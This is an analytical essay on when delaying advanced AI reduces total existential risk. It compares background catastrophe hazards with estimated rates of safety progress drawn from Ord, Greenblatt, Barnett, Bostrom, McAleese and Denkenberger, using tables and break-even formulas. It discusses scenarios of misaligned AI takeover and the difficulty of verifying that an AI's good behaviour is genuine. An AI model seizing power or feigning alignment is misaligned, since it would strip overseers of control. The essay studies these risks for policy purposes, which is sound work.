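Pandemics could make a real difference to the background risk, and the evidence on them is mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, though experts had expected them to take at least a couple of years. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky laboratory research continued much as before. Ord also expected language models to let more people engineer a pathogen unless developers removed that ability. So some of the background risk may come from AI that already exists, and delaying a more advanced system would not remove it.

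### What other people have estimated

Ord's 0.09% lies within a wide range of estimates. The oldest broad comparison is a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The latest large one is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) answered the same questions and tried to persuade each other. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

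The other estimates below come from Aird. The yearly rates are conversions from the originals.

| Estimate | Basis | What it covers | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 | Median answers | Extinction by 2100, AI taken out | 0.17% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Separate figures for each danger | Extinction or permanent collapse, AI taken out | 0.01% |
| Metaculus, July 2019 | Median of an online forecasting community | Extinction by 2100, AI included | 0.01% |
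| MacAskill, 2019–20 | Personal judgement | Existential catastrophe this century, AI included | 0.01% |
| Ord, 2020 | Personal judgement, by danger | Existential catastrophe by 2120, AI taken out | 0.09% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Median answers | Extinction by 2100, AI taken out | 0.04% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Median answers | Extinction by 2100, AI taken out | 0.008% |

Subtracting the median AI risk from the median total risk in a survey is crude, because the result may not match any respondent's view. The highest and lowest rates in the table differ by a factor of about twenty, and a few estimates not in the table are higher. In 2009, Wells put the yearly chance of extinction at 0.3–0.4%. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, which works out at about 0.7% a year, but civilisation could collapse and later recover.

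Like Ord's list, the other two that break the total down by danger rely heavily on speculative estimates. About 98% of Pamlin and Armstrong's total comes from two entries, "ecological catastrophe" and "an uncertain risk", each at 0.5% a century. In the 2008 survey, the largest non-AI danger was weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, at 5%, the same as for AI. Twelve years later, Ord grouped all of nanotechnology with four other dangers and gave the whole group 2%. If estimates of a leading danger can fall that much without any event to prompt it, Ord's speculative estimates may not last either.

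The same disagreement extends to engineered pandemics. In a 2020 reply to Ord, James Fodor put the risk of extinction from them at 0.0002% over a century, more than 15,000 times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor warned that his numbers "should not be taken very seriously", and they cover only extinction. Replacing Ord's row with his would cut λ only from 0.09% to about 0.06%, because the other two speculative rows would remain.

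For nuclear war, by contrast, some estimates are higher than Ord's. A 2018 model by Dave Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global disaster, implies that the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's expected long-run potential by 0.29% a year, about 290 times Ord's rate for nuclear catastrophe. To estimate the damage such a war would do, he surveyed 31 researchers and received seven replies, including his own. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.05%. Both figures measure expected loss of value, including losses from wars that leave the future worse without ruining it, so they are likely higher than the probability of an existential catastrophe.

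Aird cautions that the people in his database had often read one another's estimates, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. The highest figures are also likely to be too high, because the highest of many uncertain guesses tend to be those with the largest upward errors, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. A June 2026 EA Forum post, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applies this idea to existential risk. A 50,000-fold overestimate in Ord's table would make the background hazard negligible for any delay people are likely to consider.

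### Extinction is the narrower event

Ord's 1 in 6 covers an irrevocable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, but many readers treat it as the chance of extinction alone. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) does so in its headline, though the article quotes his phrase "existential catastrophe". The interviewers at 80,000 Hours also described the table as covering extinction, and Ord had to explain that it was broader.

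In 2012 the climate scientist Luke Oman estimated that a nuclear war that put 150 million tonnes of black carbon into the atmosphere would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing human extinction. Ord puts the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's potential at 2%, which is 200 to 2,000 times higher. They may not disagree much about the war itself, since Ord also counts outcomes in which people survive but never rebuild.

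Break-even models need to count permanent collapse as well as extinction, because either would destroy the future that a safe launch would have secured. The extinction surveys in the table above are therefore likely to understate λ. How much they understate it depends on whether survivors usually recover from a global collapse, and there are no past cases to judge from.

### Some estimates already assume that AI arrives

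Ord thinks there is about an even chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century. If that AI is safe and ends the other dangers, as the simplest break-even models suppose, his 8.7% covers fewer than a hundred years of exposure to background risk. If AI arrives in half of all cases, at mid-century on average, humanity would be exposed for about 75 years on average, and λ would be about 0.12% a year instead of 0.09%.

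The estimates also assume that people respond to the dangers. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity mostly ignored these risks, the total would be about 1 in 3, double his estimate. If the risks from AI and from everything else both doubled, the background hazard would be about 0.18% a year. A government that delays AI might also take biosecurity more seriously, in which case the original, lower figure is more suitable.

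### Overlapping rows

Adding the rows together assumes that each catastrophe has one cause. Ord thought that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk this century, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is 17 times his estimate for nuclear war. Most of that risk would come from war making other dangers worse, for instance by encouraging military research in biology or a reckless race to build AI, and it is already counted in the rows for those dangers. Adding 1.7 points for war to the total would count much of it twice.

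AI risk may overlap with the other rows too. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that it is unclear whether the 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" covers only systems that pursue their own goals or also a dictator who uses an obedient system to seize power. If it excludes the dictator, that risk could fall under "lasting dystopias" in the "other" row, and λ would then include a danger from AI itself. Delay would postpone that danger, so it should not count as a reason to hurry.

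### A century's risk is not spread evenly

Dividing a century's risk by a hundred gives the average annual risk, but a decision about delay depends on the risk in the next few years. In 2020, Ord said he didn't really think catastrophes from AI or engineered pandemics could happen the following year, though they might well happen within the century. He also thought there was a decent chance that total risk would start to fall as humanity began to take it seriously.

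So the hazard from engineered pandemics was probably well below its century average in 2020. If it had started at zero that year and risen steadily enough to produce Ord's 1 in 30 by 2120, it would be about 0.004% in 2026, an eighth of the average. This is only an illustration, and progress in biology may already have pushed the hazard higher. But if the danger grows with technology, spreading the risk evenly over the century probably overstates the background risk during a short delay now and understates it during a later one.

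### Low, central and high values

| | Yearly hazard (λ) | Risk over ten years | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Central | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1% | 9.5% |
| High | 0.3% (1 in 333) | 3% | 26% |

The central estimate of background risk is 0.09% a year, taken from Ord and rounded to one digit because his table isn't precise enough for a second. Allowing for the years after a safe AI arrives raises the estimate to 0.12%. The uneven spread of the risk and the optimizer's curse lower it, but nobody can calculate by how much. The only other list that covers the relevant event and gives AI its own row is Pamlin and Armstrong's, and its total without AI is about one-ninth of Ord's. For a delay of a few years starting in 2026, the true figure is more likely to be below 0.1% than above it.

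The low value matches Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate and is close to the superforecasters' figure. After the 0.3% a century from better-understood dangers, it leaves about 0.7% for engineered pandemics and everything speculative. Giving these no weight would lower the value to 0.003% a year, but that requires near-certainty that nobody will build a pathogen capable of ending civilisation in the next hundred years.

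The high value comes from tripling every non-AI risk in Ord's table, the most his stated margin allows, which gives 0.28% a year. Wells's estimate is slightly higher, at 0.3–0.4%, and the 2008 survey gives 0.17% with AI excluded. A hazard much above 0.3% would require a specific danger that is both likely and hard to recover from. For nuclear war, the best-studied candidate, only Denkenberger's model comes close to a risk that high.

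## How much does a year of delay reduce the risk from AI?

People have published estimates of the background hazard for nearly two decades, but the rate of safety progress, γ, has had much less attention. Binder used 10% a year as an example, and McAleese guessed one percentage point a year. Nobody has launched an advanced AI, so γ can't be measured by comparing early launches with late ones. The available estimates are a handful of judgements by people who follow the field, and they range from almost no reduction to more than half of the remaining risk in a single year.

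### An argument on LessWrong

Users of the forum LessWrong argued about this at length in May 2025. Grace (2025) had written in *Winning the power to lose* that the stakes of AI risk "put most of us on the same side", because everyone gains from a great future and from surviving. Matthew Barnett, a self-described accelerationist, replied in the comments that people often disagree about values as well as facts. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered Barnett.

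Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at roughly 4%, and he was very sceptical that a one-year pause would lower it much. He thought good safety research depends on constant feedback from building AI and using it in the world, which a pause would cut off. He also thought the theoretical research associated with LessWrong had done almost nothing to make existing systems safer. Greenblatt replied that the forum had largely given up on such research. He counted no theoretical research and about seven pieces of empirical research among its 32 top AI posts of 2024.

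Greenblatt proposed a two-year pause at the point when AI systems can automate all safety-relevant work. Companies would stop raising the general ability of their systems but could keep deploying them, and perhaps make them cheaper and faster. He thought this would cut the risk of a misaligned AI takeover by around a half, or maybe a third. He used "takeover" to mean AI systems seizing a large share of power against their developers' intentions.

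His reason was that, by default, AI might go from matching human experts at AI research to far surpassing them in less than a year, possibly in less than four months. Developers would then have a few months to decide whether to hand safety work over to their AI systems, with little chance to see how such a handover goes. That pace would itself disrupt the feedback that Barnett wanted to protect.

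Greenblatt also compared how much alignment work developers could do with and without the pause. By default, they might have a few months with these systems and spend about 7% of their effort on alignment. With the pause, they would have two years and could spend about 70%. Roughly ten times the time and ten times the share of effort would give about a hundred times the work. To halve the risk, each tenfold increase in work would need to remove only about 29% of the remaining risk, which seems modest. But nobody has measured the returns to alignment work, and they could be much lower if progress depends more on a few hard ideas than on hours worked.

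Greenblatt saw no need for the pause if the gap between the two levels of ability looked likely to exceed two and a half years anyway, or if developers had already solved alignment robustly. The value of a year's delay therefore depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve.

So far the two men had mostly been describing different pauses. A general halt might well deprive researchers of feedback, as Barnett feared, but Greenblatt's version keeps the systems in use. Elsewhere in the thread they disagreed more directly. Greenblatt wrote that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could easily cut existential risk by a huge amount, and that "a factor of 2 feels about right". Barnett doubted that any delay, even a long and well-timed one, would cut the risk by more than a tiny amount. He acknowledged that he had said little to justify this, and his argument about feedback doesn't support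 so broad a claim. Greenblatt's factor of two is also based on intuition, though he had at least described how the extra time would be used.

### The price of a year and what it buys

Much of the thread was about a different quantity, the amount of existential risk worth accepting to get advanced AI a year sooner. Greenblatt put this threshold at 0.1%, which is easy to mistake for an estimate of γ. He would delay if a year removed more than 0.1 percentage points of risk, and he thought a well-timed year would remove far more.

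Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called Greenblatt's figure of 0.1% very aggressive. He doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to speed up AI by a year, and guessed that societies would accept something closer to 0.01%. Greenblatt explained that his figure included the chance of political shocks during a long delay. He put the risk of a shock that leaves AI in worse hands at about 1% a year. Without such shocks, and counting only deaths during the delay, the risk he would accept to avoid a year's delay fell to 0.002%, which largely resolved Habryka's objection.

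Others thought a delay had to reduce risk by more than this to be worthwhile. Logan Riggs, another commenter, reasoned that because about 1% of people die each year, a year's delay should remove at least one percentage point of risk. Michael Dickens pointed out that this holds only for someone who gives no weight to people not yet born. Barnett thought the common-sense threshold was closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

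These break-even values differ by a factor of 500, but the differences matter most to people who already think the risk is small. Greenblatt put the chance of a misaligned takeover at about 30%. Halving that over five years removes 15 percentage points, or three a year, which is above every break-even value in the thread. If the risk is Barnett's 4%, the same halving removes two points, or 0.4 a year. That is enough to justify delay if the break-even value is 0.1 points a year, but not if it is 1 point.

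Barnett also does not define "tiny." At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a year of delay breaks even if it reduces the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, so a reduction that many people would call tiny could still be enough.

### Ten years or a few months

Five months later, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (October 2025) set out five situations that differ in how much political will exists to deal with misalignment. Plan A involves strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. Plan B has one to three years of lead time, and Plan C has two to nine months. Plan E has almost no dedicated effort. His estimates of takeover risk ranged from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

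Comparing these numbers overstates how much time alone reduces the risk, because the plans differ in much more than time. A fall from 75% to 7% over ten years is about 21% of the remaining risk a year, or nearly seven percentage points a year on average. But under Plan A, governments also cooperate and companies invest heavily in safety, and both would lower the risk even on the original schedule. A company with Plan E's attitude would probably waste most of an extra decade. This suggests that γ depends heavily on who has the extra time.

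### Bostrom's phases of safety progress

Bostrom's 2026 paper addresses the question of timing on which Barnett and Greenblatt disagreed. In his simpler tables, Bostrom assumes a constant rate of safety progress and tries values from zero to 99% a year, calling 10% "moderate". He then lets the rate vary, because researchers have different things to work with at different stages of development.

Before the system exists, researchers make moderate progress. They can study weaker predecessors and devise methods that might carry over, but they don't know the final design and can't test it. Once the system exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions, raise its abilities slowly and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows because researchers use up the most promising ideas first.

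The table gives his main schedule. The last column is a worked example that assumes a launch risk of 20% on the day the system first exists.

| Stage | Length | Share of remaining risk removed, as a yearly rate | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | Up to 20 years | 5% or 10% | 20% |
| First burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
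| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 8.1% or 6.2% |
| Long tail | No end | 2% | 6.6% or 5.0% after ten more years |

The 70% annual rate applies for less than four months, so the first burst removes only 30% of the risk. The burst and the following year together remove nearly half.

On this schedule, the first year of delay after the system exists removes 43% of the remaining risk, while a year of delay before that removes 5% or 10%. If the risk is 20%, the later year lowers it by 8.6 percentage points and the earlier year by one or two. If only one year of delay is possible, it is therefore better used after the system exists, which agrees with Greenblatt's choice of timing.

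The advantage of a late year over an early one shrinks quickly. At the lower rates, the second late year removes about 12% of the remaining risk and the third about 5%, the same as an early year. If developers already plan to spend 15 months on a finished system, adding a year at the end reduces the risk no more than adding one at the beginning. An early year still helps, because the reductions multiply in Bostrom's model. Five years of early work at 5% a year leave 77% of the risk, and the windfall then halves what remains.

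Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely. The phases alone don't justify hurrying. If a 20% risk falls by 5% a year, each early year of delay removes about one percentage point of risk, while a background hazard of 0.1% a year adds less than a tenth of a point. Hurrying makes sense in his model because he also counts ordinary deaths during the wait and discounts the future by 3% a year. These two factors limit how long it is worth waiting, and the best time to wait is the months just after the system is built.

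Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate this pattern and has no data behind them, yet his answers depend heavily on them. He lists the best pause for eight versions of the schedule and seven levels of starting risk, and some pause is best in 44 of these 56 cases. In 32 of the 44, the best pause ends at exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the dates when one phase ends and the next begins. Had he let the windfall last a year, many of the recommended pauses would have been longer. His results support pausing for about as long as rapid progress lasts, but they can't be used to estimate how many months that is.

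It is also unclear when the windfall would start. Companies build stronger models in steps, and each step gives researchers a real system to examine. Some of the windfall may therefore arrive early, which would make the final burst smaller than Bostrom assumes.

### A year also buys information

Safety work can make a system safer and show how safe it already is. The models usually use γ for both effects. Bostrom separates them in one version, where the planner thinks seven values for the true risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing the test. Such tests can distinguish very high risks from tolerable ones, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

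Testing raised the expected value of the outcome in all eight versions of the schedule, but it did not always reduce the risk at launch. In one version, the average pause grew from 1.5 to about 3 years, and the average risk at launch fell from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, the average pause shrank from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the average risk rose from 15.4% to 16.9%, because a planner with good test results had less reason to wait. A year of testing can therefore be worthwhile even if it raises the average risk at launch. An estimate of γ based only on the change in launch risk would be negative for that year.

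All of this depends on decision-makers acting on the test results. A company that would launch regardless gets only the direct safety improvement.

### The estimates side by side

The table converts each estimate into the share of remaining risk that a year of delay removes. Gan's figure is the monthly rate of safety learning in the takeoff model, compounded over twelve months.

| Estimate | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Basis |
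|---|---|---|
| Barnett, one-year pause | Close to zero | Personal judgement |
| McAleese, first year from a 50% risk | 2% | A guess |
| Bostrom, before the system exists | 5–10% | Illustrative assumption |
| Greenblatt, five-year slowdown | 13% | Personal judgement |
| Greenblatt, well-timed two-year pause | 18–29% | Judgement, supported by a comparison of effort |
| Greenblatt, Plan E compared with Plan A | 21% | Judgement; mixes time with political will |
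| Bostrom, first year after the system exists | 43% | Illustrative assumption |
| Gan, during an 18-month takeoff | 64% | Forecasters' judgements |

Binder's 10% is well within the range of these estimates, but that is weak support, since three of the eight rows come from one person and two more are assumptions in a single paper. The highest figures all describe time spent when very capable systems exist or are close, while Barnett's near-zero and McAleese's 2% describe a general pause or an ordinary year of research.

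### Why the shape of the curve matters

Two forecasts can predict the same progress for next year and still imply very different delays. Under Binder's exponential curve, research can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero, which may be too optimistic. Some of the risk might come from people misusing a well-behaved system or from faults that appear only after launch, and alignment research before launch would not reduce either.

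Suppose 4 points of a 10% starting risk are beyond the reach of research, and the other 6 points shrink at 10% a year. The launch risk is then

p(T) = 0.04 + 0.06 × e^(−0.1T)

Only the second term falls with delay, so the yearly gain from waiting starts at 0.6 percentage points instead of one. If the background risk λ is 0.1% a year, the gain from another year of waiting falls to that level after about 18 years, compared with 23 without the floor. The launch risk is then about 5%, and the total risk, including background risk during the wait, is 6.7%.

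A fixed safety standard has another weakness if the risk has a floor. A planner who believes in Binder's curve would wait for the risk to fall to 1%, but on the curve with a floor it never does. Committing to launch after 23 years would instead give a total risk of 6.8%, almost the lowest available.

The next table compares this curve with four others. All start at a 10% launch risk and use a background hazard of 0.1% a year. On the "slowing" curve, risk is 10% divided by (1 + T/10), so it halves in the first ten years and takes another twenty to halve again.

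| How safety improves | Total risk if launch comes after two years | Best delay | Launch risk at the best date | Total risk at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 10% a year | 8.4% | 23 years | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Steady, with a 4% floor | 9.1% | 18 years | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Slowing | 8.5% | 22 years | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| Bostrom's phases (lower rates), from the day the system exists | 5.2% | 6 years | 4.0% | 4.6% |
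| No progress for five years, then 10% a year | 10.2% | 28 years | 1.0% | 3.7% |

Risk falls by the same share at the start under the steady and slowing curves, and the recommended date is almost the same, but the total risk is more than 50% higher under the slowing curve. It would be hard to tell the two curves apart from the first year or two of progress.

Bostrom's phases give by far the shortest delay. After six years, progress slows to removing 2% of the remaining risk a year, which is about 0.08 percentage points when the remaining risk is 4%. The background hazard is slightly more than that each year, so the planner launches. Nearly all the benefit of waiting comes before then, most of it in the first 15 months.

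The last row gives figures for the earlier case, in which years of delay do nothing to reduce the risk until a breakthrough comes. In that case Barnett would be right about a one-year pause, but waiting 28 years would be far better than launching at once. The first year of delay could instead reduce the risk a lot, and later years very little.

On these curves, a short delay of two years lowers the total risk by up to 4.8 points and, in the worst case, raises it by 0.2. None of the curves accounts for a delay making the launch itself more dangerous, as a badly designed pause might.

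### What the pauses of 2026 add

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, and Anthropic postponed one pretraining run by at least six weeks. If the launch risk is 10% and falls by 5% a year, a six-week delay reduces it by about 0.06 percentage points. The reduction is 0.12 points if the risk falls by 10% a year, and 1.3 points if it falls at the rate of Bostrom's first burst. All three exceed the roughly 0.01 points of background risk that six weeks add, but the largest is more than twenty times the smallest, and we can't tell from the pause which figure is right.

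A company that pauses can list the faults it found and repaired. To calculate γ, it would also need to know the probability of catastrophe before and after the repairs, and nobody has a way to measure either. Repairs to today's models may also do little to reduce the launch risk of a later, more capable model, which is the risk the formula uses.

Amodei's call for an extra year or two also leaves out how fast the risk would fall during that time. On the curves above, a two-year delay could leave a total risk of 5.2% or 10.2%, and the case for his proposal depends on which curve is closer to the truth. Amodei is a chief executive and thinks the time is worth its commercial cost, which is some evidence that he expects the risk to fall appreciably, but individual expectations like his were already available.

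Research on automation, such as Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, looks more promising because it can produce measurements. It provides evidence about how quickly AI systems can do alignment research, and therefore about Greenblatt's premise that a pause at the right moment would allow far more of that research. It doesn't show how much each unit of research lowers the chance of catastrophe. If research runs ten times faster but the hard part is checking whether an AI's apparent good behaviour is genuine, γ might rise by much less than ten times.

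Past progress is an equally poor guide to γ, which describes how launch risk changes when researchers get more time and the system stays the same. Safety methods have improved, but systems became more capable during the same years. If a new model is better aligned than the last one but also more able to do damage, its launch risk could be higher even though safety research went well. Separating the two effects would require holding a frontier system back for a year and estimating its risk repeatedly by the same method. The 2026 pauses lasted weeks, and even a year-long pause would yield a series of estimates rather than an observed rate of catastrophe.

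## Where does the break-even fall on published estimates?

In 2022, McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research lowers a 50% AI risk by about one percentage point, and he put state risk at 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay reduces AI risk by about 300 times as much as the state risk it adds, which strongly favors waiting.

### Where McAleese's numbers come from

Ord's 10% for AI assumes that humanity makes a serious effort this century to prevent the catastrophe. McAleese thought the risk could be 90% or higher with no alignment work at all. Researchers had done only a little by 2022, so he chose 50%, a number in between. He called this estimate very uncertain, but argued that the uncertainty matters less than it seems, because existential risks differ from one another by several orders of magnitude and a roughly correct estimate is enough to compare them.

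He expected the easiest research to come first, which would slow progress. But he also expected more researchers to join, and their work to become more relevant as the design of the first superintelligence became clearer. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel, so that risk would fall by the same amount each year.

The 0.003% is the part of Ord's background hazard that comes from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage.

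The break-even condition widens the gap further. On these figures, half of all launches would fail anyway, so the loss from a year of waiting is only about 0.0016 points, and the gain is over 600 times larger.

McAleese concluded that if state risks were the only other danger, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk. The total would be about 3%, compared with a 50% risk from AI. But he assumes that AI risk declines linearly and reaches zero after 50 years, so the remaining 950 years would add nearly all of that 3% without reducing AI risk any further.

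### The risks he left out of the 300

The 300-fold gap leaves out most of the background risk, the step risks from engineered pandemics and other technologies, which total about 8% a century. McAleese warned that these could change the result. Speeding up AI might lower total risk if step risks are higher than AI risk or growing, while delay would lower it if they are low or shrinking.

This test compares total risks, but the break-even depends on how much a year changes each of them. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, it adds nearly 0.09 points a year, bringing the total background hazard to Ord's 0.091%. Half of that hazard would affect launches that would have failed anyway, so background risk during a year's delay lowers the chance of survival by about 0.046 points. The one-point gain from delay is still about 22 times larger.

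He also compared the 8% with Ord's 10% for AI this century, although his own figure for an immediate launch was 50%. If the world waits until alignment research has removed all the AI risk, and faces the risks from every other technology in the meantime, its total risk is a little over 8%, against 50% for launching at once. On his own numbers, then, the caveat reduces the margin for error but cannot reverse the result. With a 300-fold gap, delay would still be safer even if both inputs were wrong by a factor of ten in the direction that favors launching, whereas with a 22-fold gap it would still be safer only if no more than one of them were.

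McAleese thought another year of delay might still be worthwhile, because AI is probably the largest of the step risks. He did not think this supported a delay of hundreds of years.

### A reviewer's objection to the straight line

McAleese wrote the report as a course project. A reviewer of the project, commenting on the version posted to a forum, called the straight line the core of the argument and thought McAleese had not really argued for it. The reviewer thought going from 50% to 49% should be much quicker than going from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grows exponentially.

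On the exponential curve that Binder used, each percentage point of risk takes longer to remove than the last. If research removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, going from 50% to 49% takes one year and going from 2% to 1% takes about 35. The curve stays close to the straight line for the first decade, falling to 41% while the line falls to 40%, but they diverge later. With Ord's background hazard of 0.091% a year, the best delay on the straight line is 50 years, with a total risk of about 4.4%. On the curve it is about 122 years, with a total risk of about 14%.

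The reviewer's objection is right about the long run but doesn't affect whether to wait another year. McAleese accepted that he may have underestimated diminishing returns and later added an exponential curve to his graph.

The reviewer also asked why an aligned AI would reduce every other existential risk to zero. McAleese replied that this nearly follows from his definition of an aligned superintelligence. He had also listed genetically enhanced people as a possible benefit of waiting, because they might be better at alignment research. The reviewer pointed out that they might have different values or try to dominate everyone else, and McAleese agreed that he had given the downsides too little attention.

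### A rule for a ten-year delay

A much shorter calculation appeared in the comments on *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025), which asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum to place themselves on a scale of 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. Of the 39 people who voted, about 60% wanted some kind of pause or no AGI, and 5% wanted to speed AI up. Denkenberger warned that the sample was tiny and could be badly biased.

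Denkenberger offered the calculation while explaining his vote. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a 10% risk from AI developed now, he wrote, a decade's delay makes sense if and only if it would bring the AI risk below 9%.

The survival formula gives a slightly more generous limit. Launching now gives a 90% chance of a good outcome. Launching in ten years gives e^(−0.01) × (1 − p), where p is the AI risk by then. Setting the two equal gives

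p = 1 − 0.9 × e^(0.01) ≈ 9.1%

Denkenberger subtracted the decade's full percentage point of background risk from the 10% risk of a failed launch. But one launch in ten would have failed anyway, so the background risk lowers the chance of a good outcome by only about 0.9 points. To break even, safety work has to cut the launch risk from 10% to 9.1% over the decade, or by a little under 1% of the remaining risk each year.

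The same calculation works for other starting points. For each one, the table gives the level that AI risk must fall below for a ten-year delay to be better than launching now.

| AI risk if launched now | Background hazard 0.01% a year | Background hazard 0.1% a year | Background hazard 0.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| 30% | 29.9% | 29.3% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
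| 4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.9% | almost 0 | impossible |

In the middle column, to break even, someone who puts the initial risk from AI at 50% needs ten years of research to remove only a hundredth of that risk. At 4%, research has to remove about a quarter of the risk, and at 1%, nearly all of it.

The rule compares a single delay with no delay, so it can reject a ten-year delay when a shorter one would be worthwhile. Suppose one year of work lowers the risk from 10% to 9.2% and then progress stops. The rule rejects a ten-year delay because the total risk is 10.1%, compared with 10% for launching now. A one-year delay would lower the total risk to 9.3%.

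### How dangerous would the world have to be?

The break-even condition can also be solved for the background hazard. If today's AI risk is p and safety work removes a share γ of it each year, launching at once is best only if

λ > γp / (1 − p)

With p at 10% and γ at 10% a year, the right-hand side is 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1.1% a year. Over a century, that adds up to a 67% chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Ord's figures put that chance at 7 to 9%.

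His yearly hazard is about a twelfth of the level needed to justify an immediate launch. The high value of 0.3% a year is about a quarter of that level, and even Martin Rees's pessimistic odds for civilisation imply only about 0.7% a year, which is still too low.

With Ord's background risk of 0.091% a year and an AI risk of 10%, a year's delay reduces total existential risk if it lowers AI risk by more than 0.091 × 0.9, or about 0.08 percentage points. At Binder's illustrative rate of progress, the first year of delay would lower AI risk by one percentage point.

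The next table varies all three inputs. Its fourth to sixth columns give the best delay in years for the low, central and high background hazards, and "none" means that launching immediately is best.

| AI risk now (p) | Share removed each year (γ) | Hazard needed to launch now | Best delay, λ = 0.01% | Best delay, λ = 0.1% | Best delay, λ = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% a year | 62 | 39 | 28 |
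| 50% | 2% | 2% | 231 | 118 | 67 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 648 | 220 | 58 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 46 | 23 | 12 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.22% | 150 | 37 | none |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.06% | 326 | none | none |
| 4% | 10% | 0.42% | 37 | 14 | 3 |
| 4% | 2% | 0.08% | 104 | none | none |
| 4% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 143 | none | none |
| 1% | 10% | 0.10% | 23 | about 5 weeks | none |
| 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 35 | none | none |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.005% | none | none | none |

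The delays of several centuries are a poor basis for planning because they assume that the hazard and the rate of progress stay constant for all that time. The table is more useful for seeing when the answer changes from waiting to launching.

If the AI risk is 50%, launching at once is not the best choice for any combination in the table, even when research removes only 0.5% of the risk each year. At the central hazard of 0.1%, launching at once is best when the AI risk is low or research reduces it very little. If research removes 10% of the AI risk each year (γ = 10%), launching at once is best when that risk is below about 1%. If the AI risk is 10%, launching at once is best when a year of research reduces it by less than about 0.09 percentage points.

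The 1% figure depends on γ, so quoting it alone would be a mistake. In Bostrom's schedule, the first year of delay after a system exists removes 43% of the remaining risk. If the background hazard is 0.1%, that year of delay is worthwhile unless the AI risk is already below about 0.23%. A planner who thinks a finished system is 99% safe should therefore still hold it back for the year, if Bostrom's assumption about the early months is anywhere near right.

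### Low estimates tend to come together

In the table, each input varies independently, but people who give a low estimate for AI risk often give a low one for other risks too. Taking both estimates from the same source changes the break-even point by a surprising amount. The last column below shows the share of AI risk that a year of delay must remove to break even.

| Source | AI risk this century | Background hazard | Share a year must remove |
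|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 0.091% a year | 0.8% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 3% | 0.04% | 1.3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.008% | 2.1% |
| Conference survey, 2008 | 5% | 0.17% | 3.2% |

The superforecasters' estimate of AI risk is 26 times lower than Ord's, but the progress needed for delay to break even is only about two and a half times faster. This is because they also put the background hazard low, at less than 0.01%. If it were 0.1%, an AI risk of 0.38% would look like a clear case for launching.

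These century-long risks allow for the chance that nobody builds advanced AI and for the safety work done before anyone does. The risk of launching now is probably higher, as McAleese argued when he moved from 10% to 50%, which would make the required share smaller. But the survey medians cover only extinction, and nobody knows whether including permanent collapse would raise both columns by the same factor.

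Most estimates of γ, including Binder's and Bostrom's, are above every break-even value in the last column. McAleese's 2% is above the values for Ord's pair and the tournament experts' pair, about equal to the superforecasters', and below the 2008 survey's. Matthew Barnett's estimate for a one-year pause is close to zero, which is below all of them.

### Advocates who fear the world without AI

People who argue for speed seldom give values for all three inputs. Their arguments depend on at least one of these premises: that background risk is high, that AI risk is low, that delay gains little, or that the benefits to people alive today outweigh the danger.

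*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) is a clear early statement of the premise that background risk is high. Bostrom argued that humanity will probably have to "take the gamble of superintelligence" eventually, whatever happens, and that building it before advanced nanotechnology may spare people the danger of nanotechnology's use in war or terrorism. He concluded that humanity would minimise overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

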